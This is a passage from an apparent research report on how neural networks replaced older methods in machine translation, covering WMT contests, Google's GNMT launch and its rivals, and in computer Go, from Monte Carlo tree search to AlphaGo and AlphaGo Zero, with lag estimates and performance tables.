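By September 2017, nearly all the entrants had switched to neural systems. Of the 26 papers describing that year's news translation systems, 11 have "neural" or its abbreviation in the title. This is a minimum count of the neural systems, because many teams named only their university in the title. *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) says that one system was neural in 2015 and that all were in 2017. It reports this in passing and at second hand, and "all" is slightly too strong, because one of the 26 papers describes a rule-based translator from English to Finnish.

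Many of the 2017 teams had switched to neural networks from older methods. They included several established translation groups, whereas newcomers had brought in most of the networks at ImageNet. Charles University in Prague called its 2015 paper "Chimera Strikes Again" and its 2017 paper "Chimera goes neural". Three researchers at Aalto University in Finland wrote about tuning phrase-based translation in 2015 and about extending a neural translator two years later. The organisers also changed a side contest. WMT (2015) gave participants in a contest on tuning a finished statistical model built with Moses, the standard phrase-based software, while the equivalent contest in 2017 was about training neural networks.

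Public code helped translation researchers adopt neural networks, as it had helped vision researchers. The Edinburgh team built its 2016 system on tutorial software from New York University, then released its own toolkit, Nematus, along with its trained models and back-translated text.

### Objections to neural translation

Some researchers still had good reasons to doubt neural translation in 2017. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, published that year, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles argued that neural networks translated poorly when they had little training data or were given kinds of text they had not been trained on. Koehn had helped to write Moses and run WMT, so he knew the results of both statistical and neural systems well.

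The contest results partly support the objection about data. Montreal's network did badly on Finnish in 2015, and a year later no neural system was in the leading group for Turkish. But Edinburgh's Romanian systems tied for first in both directions with fewer sentence pairs than Montreal had for Finnish. How much data a network needed therefore depended heavily on how people trained it. Back-translation and dropout lowered the requirement a good deal between 2015 and 2016 but did not remove it. Back-translation needs a usable translator in the opposite direction and plenty of text in the target language, and many of the world's languages had neither.

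Results from WMT's main contest are weak evidence of how well systems handled unfamiliar kinds of text, because the training data included a lot of news and the tests contained only news. A neural system could win in every translation direction and still do badly on medical leaflets. Back-translation could partly fix this problem too, since a team with untranslated leaflets in the target language could turn them into training pairs.

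Edinburgh's researchers had also found that their network sometimes gave a word a high probability because it fitted the translation so far, regardless of the source sentence. This can produce fluent text with the wrong meaning, an error that a reader who does not know the source language cannot detect. The team reduced the problem by training a second network to write translations from right to left and using it to rescore the first network's best 50 candidates. For English and German, this added 0.6 to 1.1 BLEU.

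### The research lag

The attention design appeared in September 2014, and English to French was among the first tasks on which neural systems matched the best statistical ones. September 2014 is the better starting date under the definition used here, although the early comparisons relied mainly on automatic BLEU scores. The alternative is September 2015, when human judges first ranked a neural system equal to the best entry at WMT.

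Neural systems were a minority of the WMT entries in August 2016 and a large majority in September 2017. The research lag was therefore between 23 and 36 months from the 2014 start, or between 11 and 24 months from the 2015 start. The longer estimate is similar to the estimate of about two and a half years for speech, and at least ten months longer than the lag in the ImageNet classification contest. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network that Google built for its public translation service a year before most WMT entries were demonstrably neural.

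## Google Translate's switch in 2016 and its rivals

Google Translate opened in 2006 and used phrase-based translation for its first ten years. By 2016 it had more than 500 million monthly users and translated 140 billion words a day. However, Lewis-Kraus (2016) reports in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, a New York Times Magazine article, that its quality had improved only slowly over the previous four years. Google then took about nine months to move its busiest languages to a neural network. Baidu had launched a large neural translation service 16 months before Google, though most news reports treated Google's as the first.

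### Baidu's early start

Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, put a neural system for Chinese–English translation online on 20 May 2015. Baidu researcher Zhongjun He (2015) describes the system in *Baidu Translate* as a recurrent encoder and decoder whose output Baidu combined with that of its statistical system. Baidu also released a version that ran on a phone without an internet connection.

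Wu Hua, who led Baidu's language technology, gave more detail at a company event in December 2016, reported in China News Service's *吴华博士讲解百度机器翻译技术*. Some engineers had worried about launching a method only a few months old when the statistical system worked well and researchers still disagreed about neural translation. The team borrowed features from the statistical system to handle unknown and missing words, and made the network translate tens of times faster. Wu said quality on Baidu's Chinese–English test rose by more than seven points. Outsiders could not check that figure, but He's paper confirms the launch date.

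In February 2016, Baidu Translate had 500 million users and handled over 100 million requests a day in 27 languages, according to China Daily's *Will translation software sound the death knell for interpreters?* (2016). Baidu did not say how many of those requests went through the neural network.

### Google's decision

Google had the research as early as anyone, because Quoc Le, a co-author of Sutskever's 2014 translation paper, worked at Google Brain, its deep-learning group. That paper used public data, while Google Translate had 100 to 1,000 times as much. Mike Schuster, also at Google Brain, set out to make the method work at that scale. Two engineers, Yonghui Wu and Zhifeng Chen, joined him in autumn 2015 and needed two months just to reproduce Le's results in TensorFlow, Google's new machine-learning software.

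In February 2016 the heads of Google Brain proposed to Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, that the company replace the old system. Hughes thought it might take three years, but Jeff Dean of Google Brain thought they could do it by the end of the year.

A month later they compared the two systems. Hughes advised against testing English to French because the old system already did it so well that an improvement would be hard to see. Schuster tested it anyway, and the network scored seven BLEU points higher. Hughes said his own team had not gained half as much in four years. Human graders, who scored sentences from 0 to 6, gave the network 0.4 points more on average, about as much as the old system had gained since it was first built. In mid-March Hughes suspended all work on the old system.

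### What GNMT added

Google's system was called Google Neural Machine Translation (GNMT). It used the encoder, decoder and attention of earlier research designs, but with many more layers. The encoder and decoder each had eight layers of long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from one word to the next.

Plain stacks of these layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight, according to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, the technical report. The team therefore added residual connections:

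output of a layer = what the layer computes + the layer's input

Each layer then only has to learn a correction to its input, and the gradient can pass back through the addition without shrinking.

To train faster, the team spread each copy of the network over eight GPUs, roughly one per layer, so that a layer could start on the first word of a sentence while the layer below worked on the second. The Montreal design ran its single encoder layer in both directions, but a layer that works backwards has to wait for the end of the sentence, so Google ran only the bottom layer of its encoder both ways.

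GNMT split rare words into "wordpieces", which are similar to Edinburgh's byte-pair units. Schuster had helped to develop wordpieces for Japanese and Korean voice search. A vocabulary of 32,000 pieces gave a BLEU score of 38.95 on a public English–French test, compared with 37.90 for whole words. Single letters scored 38.01 but took five times as long because the decoder had to produce so many of them.

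The team also changed how the program chose between candidate translations. A long translation multiplies more probabilities together, so its total tends to be lower, and an uncorrected program prefers translations that are too short. Google reduced this bias by adjusting scores for length. It also penalised candidates that seemed to skip part of the source. For each source word, the program added up the attention the word had received while the decoder wrote the translation. If the total was below 1, it added this amount to the score:

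0.2 × log(total attention)

A word with a total of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.46, and a word with a total of 1 or more does not lower it. With the best settings, the two changes raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on the English–French development set.

Most of these ideas came from earlier work. In Scientific American's *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool*, Yoshua Bengio said Google seemed to have "pulled most of the known tricks" and credited the team mainly with solid engineering.

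The basic English–French model took about six days to train on 96 of Nvidia's K80 GPUs, using 36 million public sentence pairs. That is roughly 50 times as many GPU-days as AlexNet needed, on newer hardware. Google's team ran hundreds of experiments, so the final training run was only a small part of the computing the project used. In one experiment, three more days of training to maximize a BLEU-like score raised the BLEU of a group of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings barely changed, going from 4.46 to 4.44. The team left that stage out of the tests on its production data.

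### Why speed delayed the launch

The March tests had shown that the network translated better than the old system, but in February it had needed ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. To find out how much delay people would accept, the Translate team added artificial waits for a small share of users. These users did not notice when a translation took twice or even five times as long as usual, but they did notice when it took eight times as long. The team allowed almost no slowdown for busy languages such as French and Chinese.

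Google solved this by running the network on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which trade precision for speed. The company had started designing them because of speech recognition, after Dean calculated that Google would need two or three times as many computers if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day. The design was nearly finished when neural translation first worked in 2014.

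For the TPUs, the team stored weights as 8-bit whole numbers, as speech engineers had done. It divided each weight by the largest in its row, multiplied by 127 and rounded. If the largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 51, which converts back to 0.2008. A recurrent network feeds its results back into itself, so small rounding errors can grow over a long sentence. The team therefore kept the network's running totals within a narrow range during training and stored them in 16 bits when translating.

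The technical report compares the time needed to translate 6,003 sentences from English to French on one machine. The averages per sentence are calculated from its totals.

| Hardware | Total time | Average per sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPUs | 1,322 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 31.20 |
| With a K80 GPU | 3,028 seconds | 0.50 seconds | 31.20 |
| With a TPU | 384 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 31.21 |

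The GPU was slower than the CPUs partly because the program had to move data to and from it for every word. The TPU's lead came partly from using low-precision numbers, while the CPUs and the GPU used full precision.

The average of 0.22 seconds per sentence on ordinary processors does not measure how long a user waits. In a related test with similar CPU times, the program translated 16 sentences at once. If the machine handled one such batch at a time, everyone in the batch waited about 3.4 seconds.

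Cost was another problem. At an average of 20 words a sentence, Google would have needed roughly 18,000 of these machines to translate its 140 billion words a day without TPUs, and roughly 5,000 with them. The 18 million daily translations from Chinese to English would have needed fewer than 50 machines even without TPUs, if each translation was one sentence. The chips therefore saved far more money across the whole service than on this first language pair.

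Chen told Lewis-Kraus that the system was definitely not going to work without TPUs. This was probably true for Google, given its large network and huge number of users. A smaller service could manage without them. *Real and honest quality evaluation data* (2016), a consultant's blog post, describes a team that ran neural translation without GPUs or TPUs at a fraction of the cost.

### From one language pair to a hundred languages

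The TPUs did not work properly at first, and Wu and a hardware engineer spent two months fixing the problems. On 7 September 2016, Google switched 10% of its users to neural Chinese-to-English translation without telling them.

On 27 September, Le and Schuster (2016) announced in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that the network now handled all Chinese-to-English translations in Google's web and mobile apps. Chinese to English was one of more than 10,000 language pairs Google supported.

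The wider launch came on 15 November, as Eadicicco (2016) reported in *Why Google's Translation App Is About to Get Much Better*. It covered translation to and from English for eight languages: French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. According to Google's *Found in translation*, these accounted for over 35% of all queries, so most queries still went to the old system.

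Google planned to add about eight languages a month and finish all 103 by the end of 2017. Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese came next, with others due over the following weeks, according to Google's *Higher quality neural translations for a bunch more languages*.

### What "60% fewer errors" meant

Google claimed in its technical report that GNMT cut translation errors by an average of 60% compared with the company's older phrase-based system. The figure came from ratings of translation quality, not a count of individual mistakes. For each language pair, Google took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations by the old system, GNMT and a human translator. Scores ran from 0 for complete nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation.

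The "reduction in errors" is the share of the gap between the old system and the human translator that GNMT closed:

reduction = (GNMT score − old score) / (human score − old score)

For Chinese to English, this is (4.26 − 3.69) / (4.64 − 3.69), or 60%. The last column below instead shows how far GNMT closed the gap between the old system's score and a perfect 6.

| Direction | Old system | GNMT | Human | Google's reduction | Gap to 6 closed |
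|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |

By the second measure, the average improvement is about a third. Google's measure is defensible because even human translations scored well below 6, but it is sensitive to small changes in scores when the old system was already close to the human score. If GNMT's average for French to English had been 0.05 points lower, the reduction would have been about 69% instead of 83%.

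A separate test supports a gain of about this size. On 500 English–French sentences from WMT, raters gave an outside phrase-based system 3.87, a group of Google's networks 4.46 and the human translations 4.82. The networks closed 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translations.

### The claim about human translators

Google gave its report the subtitle "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation", and news sites made stronger claims. In *Google Translate is even better now*, Mair quotes a Quartz headline in which the tool "scores nearly identically to human translators".

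Several specialists objected in Slator's *Hyperbolic experts weigh in on Google Neural Translate*. Rico Sennrich of Edinburgh said that the subtitle "raises wrong expectations", because the raters had judged simple sentences out of context. He was also surprised that such large models did no better than recent published work. His own group's 2016 system scored 26.6 BLEU on an English–German test, compared with Google's best result of 26.3. The consultant Kirti Vashee doubted that people could reliably compare more than two translations at a time, and accused Google of presenting BLEU gains of around 10% as error reductions of 55 to 85%.

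Schuster replied that the percentages came from human ratings, not BLEU scores. He was right, so Vashee's comparison does not work. Schuster also defended the report's claim that GNMT approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators, because the full sentence limited it to "some of our test sets". The sentence did include that limit, but the subtitle did not. Lewis-Kraus describes Schuster as frustrated with the headlines and quotes him calling the result "much better than it was before, but not as good as humans".

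Joss Moorkens of Dublin City University told Slator that in his group's tests on educational texts, people clearly preferred neural translations to statistical ones but did not always correct them faster. The neural systems made far fewer mistakes in word order but still chose wrong words.

Google itself warned in its announcement that GNMT could drop words, mistranslate names and ignore the rest of the paragraph. In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested the service for The Atlantic, partly to combat what he called exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence, and found it a long way from real understanding. ArtsJournal excerpted his article as *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* replied that Hofstadter was criticising the service for not being as good as he was. The comparison with phrase-based translation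 matters more for dating the switch, and Sennrich accepted Google's claim of a substantial improvement over that method.

### The rival services

Companies often announced a neural system well before most of their users had it. The table gives the main dates up to 2018.

| Service | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 20 May 2015 | Chinese–English, combined with the statistical system |
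| Systran | August 2016 | Neural engine announced, with a first release due in October |
| Google | 27 September 2016 | All Chinese-to-English translation in its apps |
| Google | 15 November 2016 | Eight languages to and from English |
| Microsoft | 15 November 2016 | All speech translation, but text only on request for developers |
| Microsoft | 19 April 2017 | All text between English, Chinese and Japanese in its apps and on Bing |
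| Facebook | 3 August 2017 | All translation on the site |
| DeepL | 2017 | New service, neural from the start |

Systran, a long-established translation company, sold software to businesses. Its October 2016 release was to begin with a beta test, so its date is harder to compare with those of the free public services.

Microsoft (2016) said that its neural systems covered languages that made up more than 80% of its daily translations. Developers had to select a special category to get neural text translation, so the figure does not measure how many translations were neural. Five months later, in April, Microsoft (2017) announced the switch to neural translation in its apps and on Bing. In November 2017, neural translation covered 21 languages, but the service for developers used it by default only for Chinese and Hindi, according to a later post by Microsoft (2017).

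According to Slator, Facebook began its switch in 2016 and was about halfway through by April 2017. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* describes the finished system, which made 4.5 billion translations a day and had BLEU scores averaging 11% higher than the old one's. Early tests had suggested that neural translation would need too much computing power to be practical. Engineers then made the network 2.5 times as efficient, partly by using lower-precision weights and partly by limiting the vocabulary for each sentence.

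DeepL, a German company, had no phrase-based translation service to replace. According to Slator, it claimed that translators in the company's own blind test preferred its output by three to one over that of Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

### One model for every direction

Google's translation team had to replace almost everything between the input sentence and the output, whereas speech engineers could put a neural network inside an existing recogniser and keep the dictionary and the search program. The team also had to do this for each language pair, because a network trained to translate Chinese into English cannot translate Turkish into Korean.

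With 103 languages there are 103 × 102, or 10,506, possible translation directions. Services avoid building a separate model for most of these by translating through English. They translate Chinese to Spanish, for example, by going from Chinese to English and then from English to Spanish, so 103 languages need only 204 models. Microsoft used the same method to improve translation for languages that did not yet have a neural system, since one step could be neural and the other statistical. Errors in the first step carry over into the second.

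Even a few hundred models take a lot of work. In May 2016 Hughes put someone in charge of each language pair, and at least 20 people at a time ran week-long experiments. Facebook had a separate model for each of its more than 2,000 translation directions and ran thousands of experiments over several months to find good settings. For English to Spanish, better settings alone raised BLEU by 3.7%.

Multilingual models reduce this work by sharing parts of a network between languages. In 2015, Baidu's researchers found that using one encoder with a separate decoder for each target language improved translation for languages with little training data. By November 2016, Google had a model that could give reasonable translations between two languages it had never been trained on as a pair, according to Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Takes on Translation*. The first launches came too early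 to benefit much, and Facebook was still exploring multilingual models in August 2017.

### The deployment and follower lags

The deployment lag from the attention paper of September 2014 was eight months to Baidu's launch, 24 months to Google's first launch and 26 months to Google's eight-language launch. Baidu's launch fits the definition best. Its system still used statistical translation, but Google's first neural speech recogniser also kept much of the older method. If a service must drop the old method completely for at least one language pair to count, the lag is Google's 24 months. If the count starts in September 2015, when human judges at WMT first ranked a neural system equal to the best, Google's lag is 12 months and Baidu's launch came four months before the starting date.

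Google took about as long to turn neural research into a public product in translation as in speech. The lag from the first competitive result was 24 months in translation and 22 months in speech, counting from the Bing result. Google's neural translation reached the public just over four years after its neural speech recogniser mostly because the first competitive results in the two fields were 47 months apart. The translation team had to replace far more of the old system, but it had better software, more GPUs and the TPUs to help. Replacing the whole pipeline probably had a greater effect on how long Google needed to cover its remaining languages than on the time to the first launch.

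How long rivals took to follow depends on whether a partial switch counts. Three of Baidu's four established rivals in the table (Systran, Google and Microsoft) had introduced neural translation by mid-November 2016, 18 months after Baidu. The fourth, Facebook, completed its switch 27 months after Baidu's launch. Microsoft followed seven weeks after Google's first launch, and Facebook finished just over ten months after it.

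Seven weeks is too short for Microsoft to have built its system in response to Google's. Facebook's head of translation engineering had said in June 2016, before Google's launch, that phrase-based translation had reached the end of its natural life. These companies were probably responding to the same published research, so the short gaps between their launches are weak evidence of how long it takes to copy a rival's product.

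## Go, from move prediction to AlphaGo

In October 2015, while Google's engineers were still working on neural translation, AlphaGo beat a professional Go player. The program came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before. Go had no public service comparable to voice search or Google Translate, so most of the dates for deep learning's replacement of older methods in Go come from papers and matches.

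### Why chess methods did not work

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A chess program looks several moves ahead and applies an evaluation function to the positions it reaches. Looking ahead is much harder in Go because there are more legal moves per turn. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. That makes about 1.5 million possible four-move sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

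The other problem was that nobody could write a good evaluation function, and faster computers would not have solved it. Adding up the values of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning in chess, but counting stones is little help in Go, because some stones are already effectively captured and some of the empty area already belongs to one side. In 1994, the program that won the computer world championship lost all three of its games against young players, despite starting each with a 15-stone advantage.

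### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, a method that needs no evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves from it until the game ends, and records only who won. Go programmers call these random games playouts or rollouts. If 73% of playouts after move A end in a win, compared with 54% after move B, A is probably better.

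*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the method as a cycle of four steps. The program follows its tree of possible moves from the current position to a position at the edge of the tree, plays one random game from there, adds the result to the record of every position along the path, and then adds a new position to the tree. It uses most of its cycles on moves that have done well so far, but also tries moves that it has tested in only a few random games. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10.

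Programmers then made the playouts less random. They added rules for saving stones from immediate capture, and small patterns that suggested a reply to the last move. Coulom's program Crazy Stone learned its patterns from expert games and could predict 35% of experts' moves.

The results were much better than in the 1990s. In 2009 Fuego, which Schaeffer and Müller helped develop, beat one of the world's best players without a handicap, though on a small 9-by-9 board. In March 2013 Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Yoshio Ishida on the full board with a four-stone head start, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur. By 2014, however, Schaeffer and colleagues were reporting that progress had slowed.

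### Early neural networks for Go

Researchers had been trying neural networks on Go for twenty years. In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph and his colleagues trained a small convolutional network through self-play, and it beat a simple hand-written program. NeuroGo, a more elaborate network from 1996, matched the conventional program GNU Go on the 9 by 9 board but played at a beginner's level on the full-size board.

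Others trained networks to predict the moves of expert players. A 2003 network predicted 25% of professionals' moves and consistently lost to GNU Go. In 2008 Vinod Nair and Ilya Sutskever, later a co-author of AlexNet, reached 34.6% with a single hidden layer, about as accurate as the best pattern-based programs. Their network still could not play at a reasonable level, and without the previous moves as input, its accuracy fell to 21.8%.

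### Two papers in December 2014

Two groups independently returned to move prediction with much deeper networks and published within weeks of each other. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained an eight-layer network for four days on one consumer graphics card. They used two datasets of about 15 million training positions each, one from professional games and one from games by strong players on the KGS internet server. The network predicted 41.1% of the professionals' moves and 44.4% of the KGS players' moves, compared with earlier records of 36.9% and 40.9%.

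The network also played games by choosing the move it rated most probable. Without looking ahead, it won 85 to 91% of games against GNU Go and 12 to 14% against Fuego, which had ten seconds per move to search.

The other group combined researchers from DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games and used 50 GPUs for the main training run. Their 12-layer network predicted 55% of moves. Aja Huang, a co-author and 6-dan amateur, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions, a difference within the margin of error.

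Maddison and colleagues also trained smaller networks, which help to explain why earlier attempts had failed. The table includes the Edinburgh network for comparison.

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters per layer | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |
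| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | 44.4% | 86% |

The smallest network was only slightly more accurate than the one from 2008 and almost always lost. Most of the improvement therefore came from using larger networks, which GPUs had now made practical.

Prediction accuracy is not a perfect guide to playing strength. The Edinburgh network won more games than a three-layer network that predicted expert moves better. Clark and Storkey had left previous moves out of its input because a network given them can score well by predicting that the next move will be near the last one. They expected this to hurt play against opponents who make mistakes. Maddison and colleagues included the previous moves and did not test whether this hurt their network's play.

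The 12-layer network did well against programs that used Monte Carlo tree search only when their searches were limited. It won 47% of its games against the open-source program Pachi when Pachi made 10,000 playouts per move, but 11% when Pachi made 100,000. Both groups suggested combining a network with tree search, and Maddison and colleagues built a first version, which beat the network alone in 87% of games when it made 100,000 playouts per move.

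### AlphaGo's networks

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo, used three neural networks and a fast pattern-based predictor. Silver and colleagues describe how they trained each one.

The first was a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. It had 13 layers and learned from KGS games in the same way as the earlier network. The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of moves, but the team did not use it in matches. It took 55 milliseconds to assess a position, compared with about 5 for a version that predicted 55.4%. When the team put both into AlphaGo's search, the slower version won only 5% of the games, because the program could examine far fewer positions.

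Predicting human moves is not the same as winning, so the team made a copy of the policy network and trained it further through self-play. It played 1.28 million games against its own earlier versions. After each game the computer adjusted the weights by

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(move played)

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This makes every move of a won game more probable and every move of a lost game less probable. Good moves in lost games suffer unfairly, but over a great many games a good move occurs more often in wins than in losses. Without any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 playouts per move. The 2014 network had won 11%.

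The third was a value network, the evaluation function that Go programs had lacked. It estimates the result of a game from a given position, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, because each game contains a couple of hundred similar positions with the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated over 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The errors were then 0.226 and 0.234, so what the network had learned also applied to new positions.

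AlphaGo also kept playouts, choosing their moves with a fast predictor that matched the expert's move only 24.2% of the time but took just two millionths of a second per move.

### How the search used them

AlphaGo's search was still Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation it moves down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

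Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in the position, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. The second term favours moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and it shrinks for each move as the search tries that move more often.

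Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from the current position, divided among three moves.

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The next simulation tries B, because it has been tried much less than A. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one playout. If the network gives 0.2 and the playout ends in a loss (−1), the average is −0.4. B's average falls to −0.07 and its total to about 0.65, so the following simulation tries B again. If B keeps doing badly, the search will return to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

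AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only on human games than with the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose a wider variety of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best move.

They also measured what each part contributed by leaving parts out. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 230 points above another should win about 79% of their games.

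| Program, five seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only, no deep networks | 1,457 |

Even without the value network, AlphaGo won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone. So adding a deep policy network to tree search, as both groups had proposed in 2014, was enough to beat the best existing programs by a wide margin, at least on DeepMind's hardware.

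### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Running on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When the program Crazy Stone started with four extra stones, the kind of advantage it had needed against a professional in 2013, AlphaGo still won 77% of their games.

DeepMind used a version of AlphaGo that ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs for its match with Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. AlphaGo won all five formal games, played between 5 and 9 October 2015. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which had less thinking time and, by prior agreement, did not count. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, but the public did not hear about the match until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) introduced the program in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog.

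Fan Hui was much weaker than the world's best players. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, and won four games to one. DeepMind had enlarged the networks since October and trained the value network on games played by the full AlphaGo program instead of the policy network alone. The program now ran on 48 of Google's TPUs, the chips that also made neural translation practical later that year. DeepMind later rated the Lee Sedol version almost 600 Elo points above the one that had played Fan Hui.

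### What experts had forecast

The *Nature* paper says that people had believed a victory like the one over Fan Hui to be "at least a decade away". Two of the three works it cites in support, surveys by Jonathan Schaeffer and Martin Müller, date from 2000 and 2002, more than a decade before the match.

The third is an article by Alan Levinovitz in *Wired*, published on 12 May 2014, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014). Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 17 months after the article and Lee Sedol 22 months after it. Coulom's estimate was far too long, but more tentative than "at least a decade".

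Other forecasts look better. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who led the engineering of the chess computer Deep Blue, gave much the same ten-year estimate in 2007, and was right to within about a year. In their July 2014 article with Kishimoto, Schaeffer and Müller wrote only that programs would "eventually" match the best players, without repeating any date. They expected this to come from better Monte Carlo search with a little added knowledge.

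Coulom was writing one of the two best Go programs, and his estimate was reasonable for a method whose progress had slowed. New evidence came seven months later, in December 2014, from the two papers on deep networks. A forecaster who revised their estimate then would have done so ten months before the Fan Hui match. Only people who knew about DeepMind's project could have known how much effort was going into it.

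### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Its training still began with human games. Later that year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. They also removed the playouts and the hand-designed inputs, such as the number of stones a move would capture, and replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that produced both outputs.

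AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and learned from its own search. Before each move in a self-play game, it ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network. If the network gave a move a probability of 30% but the search spent 960 simulations (60%) on it, training would push the network's probability towards 60%. Training also pushed the network's estimate of the game's result towards the actual result. The improved network guided a better search in the next round of games, which provided better training targets.

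After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It played on 4 TPUs, while the older version used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

The 160,000 human games were therefore useful but not essential. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It was better at predicting human moves and played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day. Some of the gain over the version that beat Lee Sedol came from the network's design rather than from self-play. Residual connections, which Google Translate also used, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

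### When other programs followed

Crazy Stone and Zen were the strongest commercial programs when DeepMind tested them in 2015, and both still used Monte Carlo tree search without deep networks. Facebook researchers were already working on a program that combined tree search with deep networks, which Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu presented at a conference in 2016. Crazy Stone and Zen both added deep networks that year. DeepMind did not release its program, so in late 2017 volunteers began pooling their computers to train Leela Zero, an open-source program meant to reproduce AlphaGo Zero.

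Programmers could keep their tree search and add a network to suggest moves, much as speech engineers had kept their decoder. AlphaGo kept both the search and the playouts at first.

### How much depended on DeepMind's spending

Most of what AlphaGo needed was already available to other researchers. Records of KGS games were free to download. Convolutional networks and the self-play training rule dated from before 2000, and Monte Carlo tree search was eight years old when the 2014 papers appeared. Clark and Storkey got their results in four days with one gaming card, so a lack of money cannot explain why Go programs had no deep networks in 2013.

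AlphaGo could also play well without a data centre. With 48 CPUs and a single GPU, it had an Elo rating of 2,181 at two seconds per move, about 250 points above Crazy Stone at five seconds. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs and was rated only 250 points higher than the 8-GPU version.

Training AlphaGo's three networks took about three weeks, one day and one week respectively on 50 GPUs. That is roughly 1,450 GPU-days, about a hundred times as much as AlexNet, excluding the self-play games for the value network and all failed experiments. No Go company could have justified such an effort from sales. According to University of Alberta course notes, the world market for Go software was worth about a million dollars a year, while Google paid over $500 million for DeepMind in 2014.

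AlphaGo Zero needed still more computing power. Each search in its self-play games took about 0.4 seconds. If an average game lasted 200 moves, playing 4.9 million games in three days meant running about 1,500 searches at once. These searches ran on TPUs, which others could not buy because Google kept them for its own services and cloud customers.

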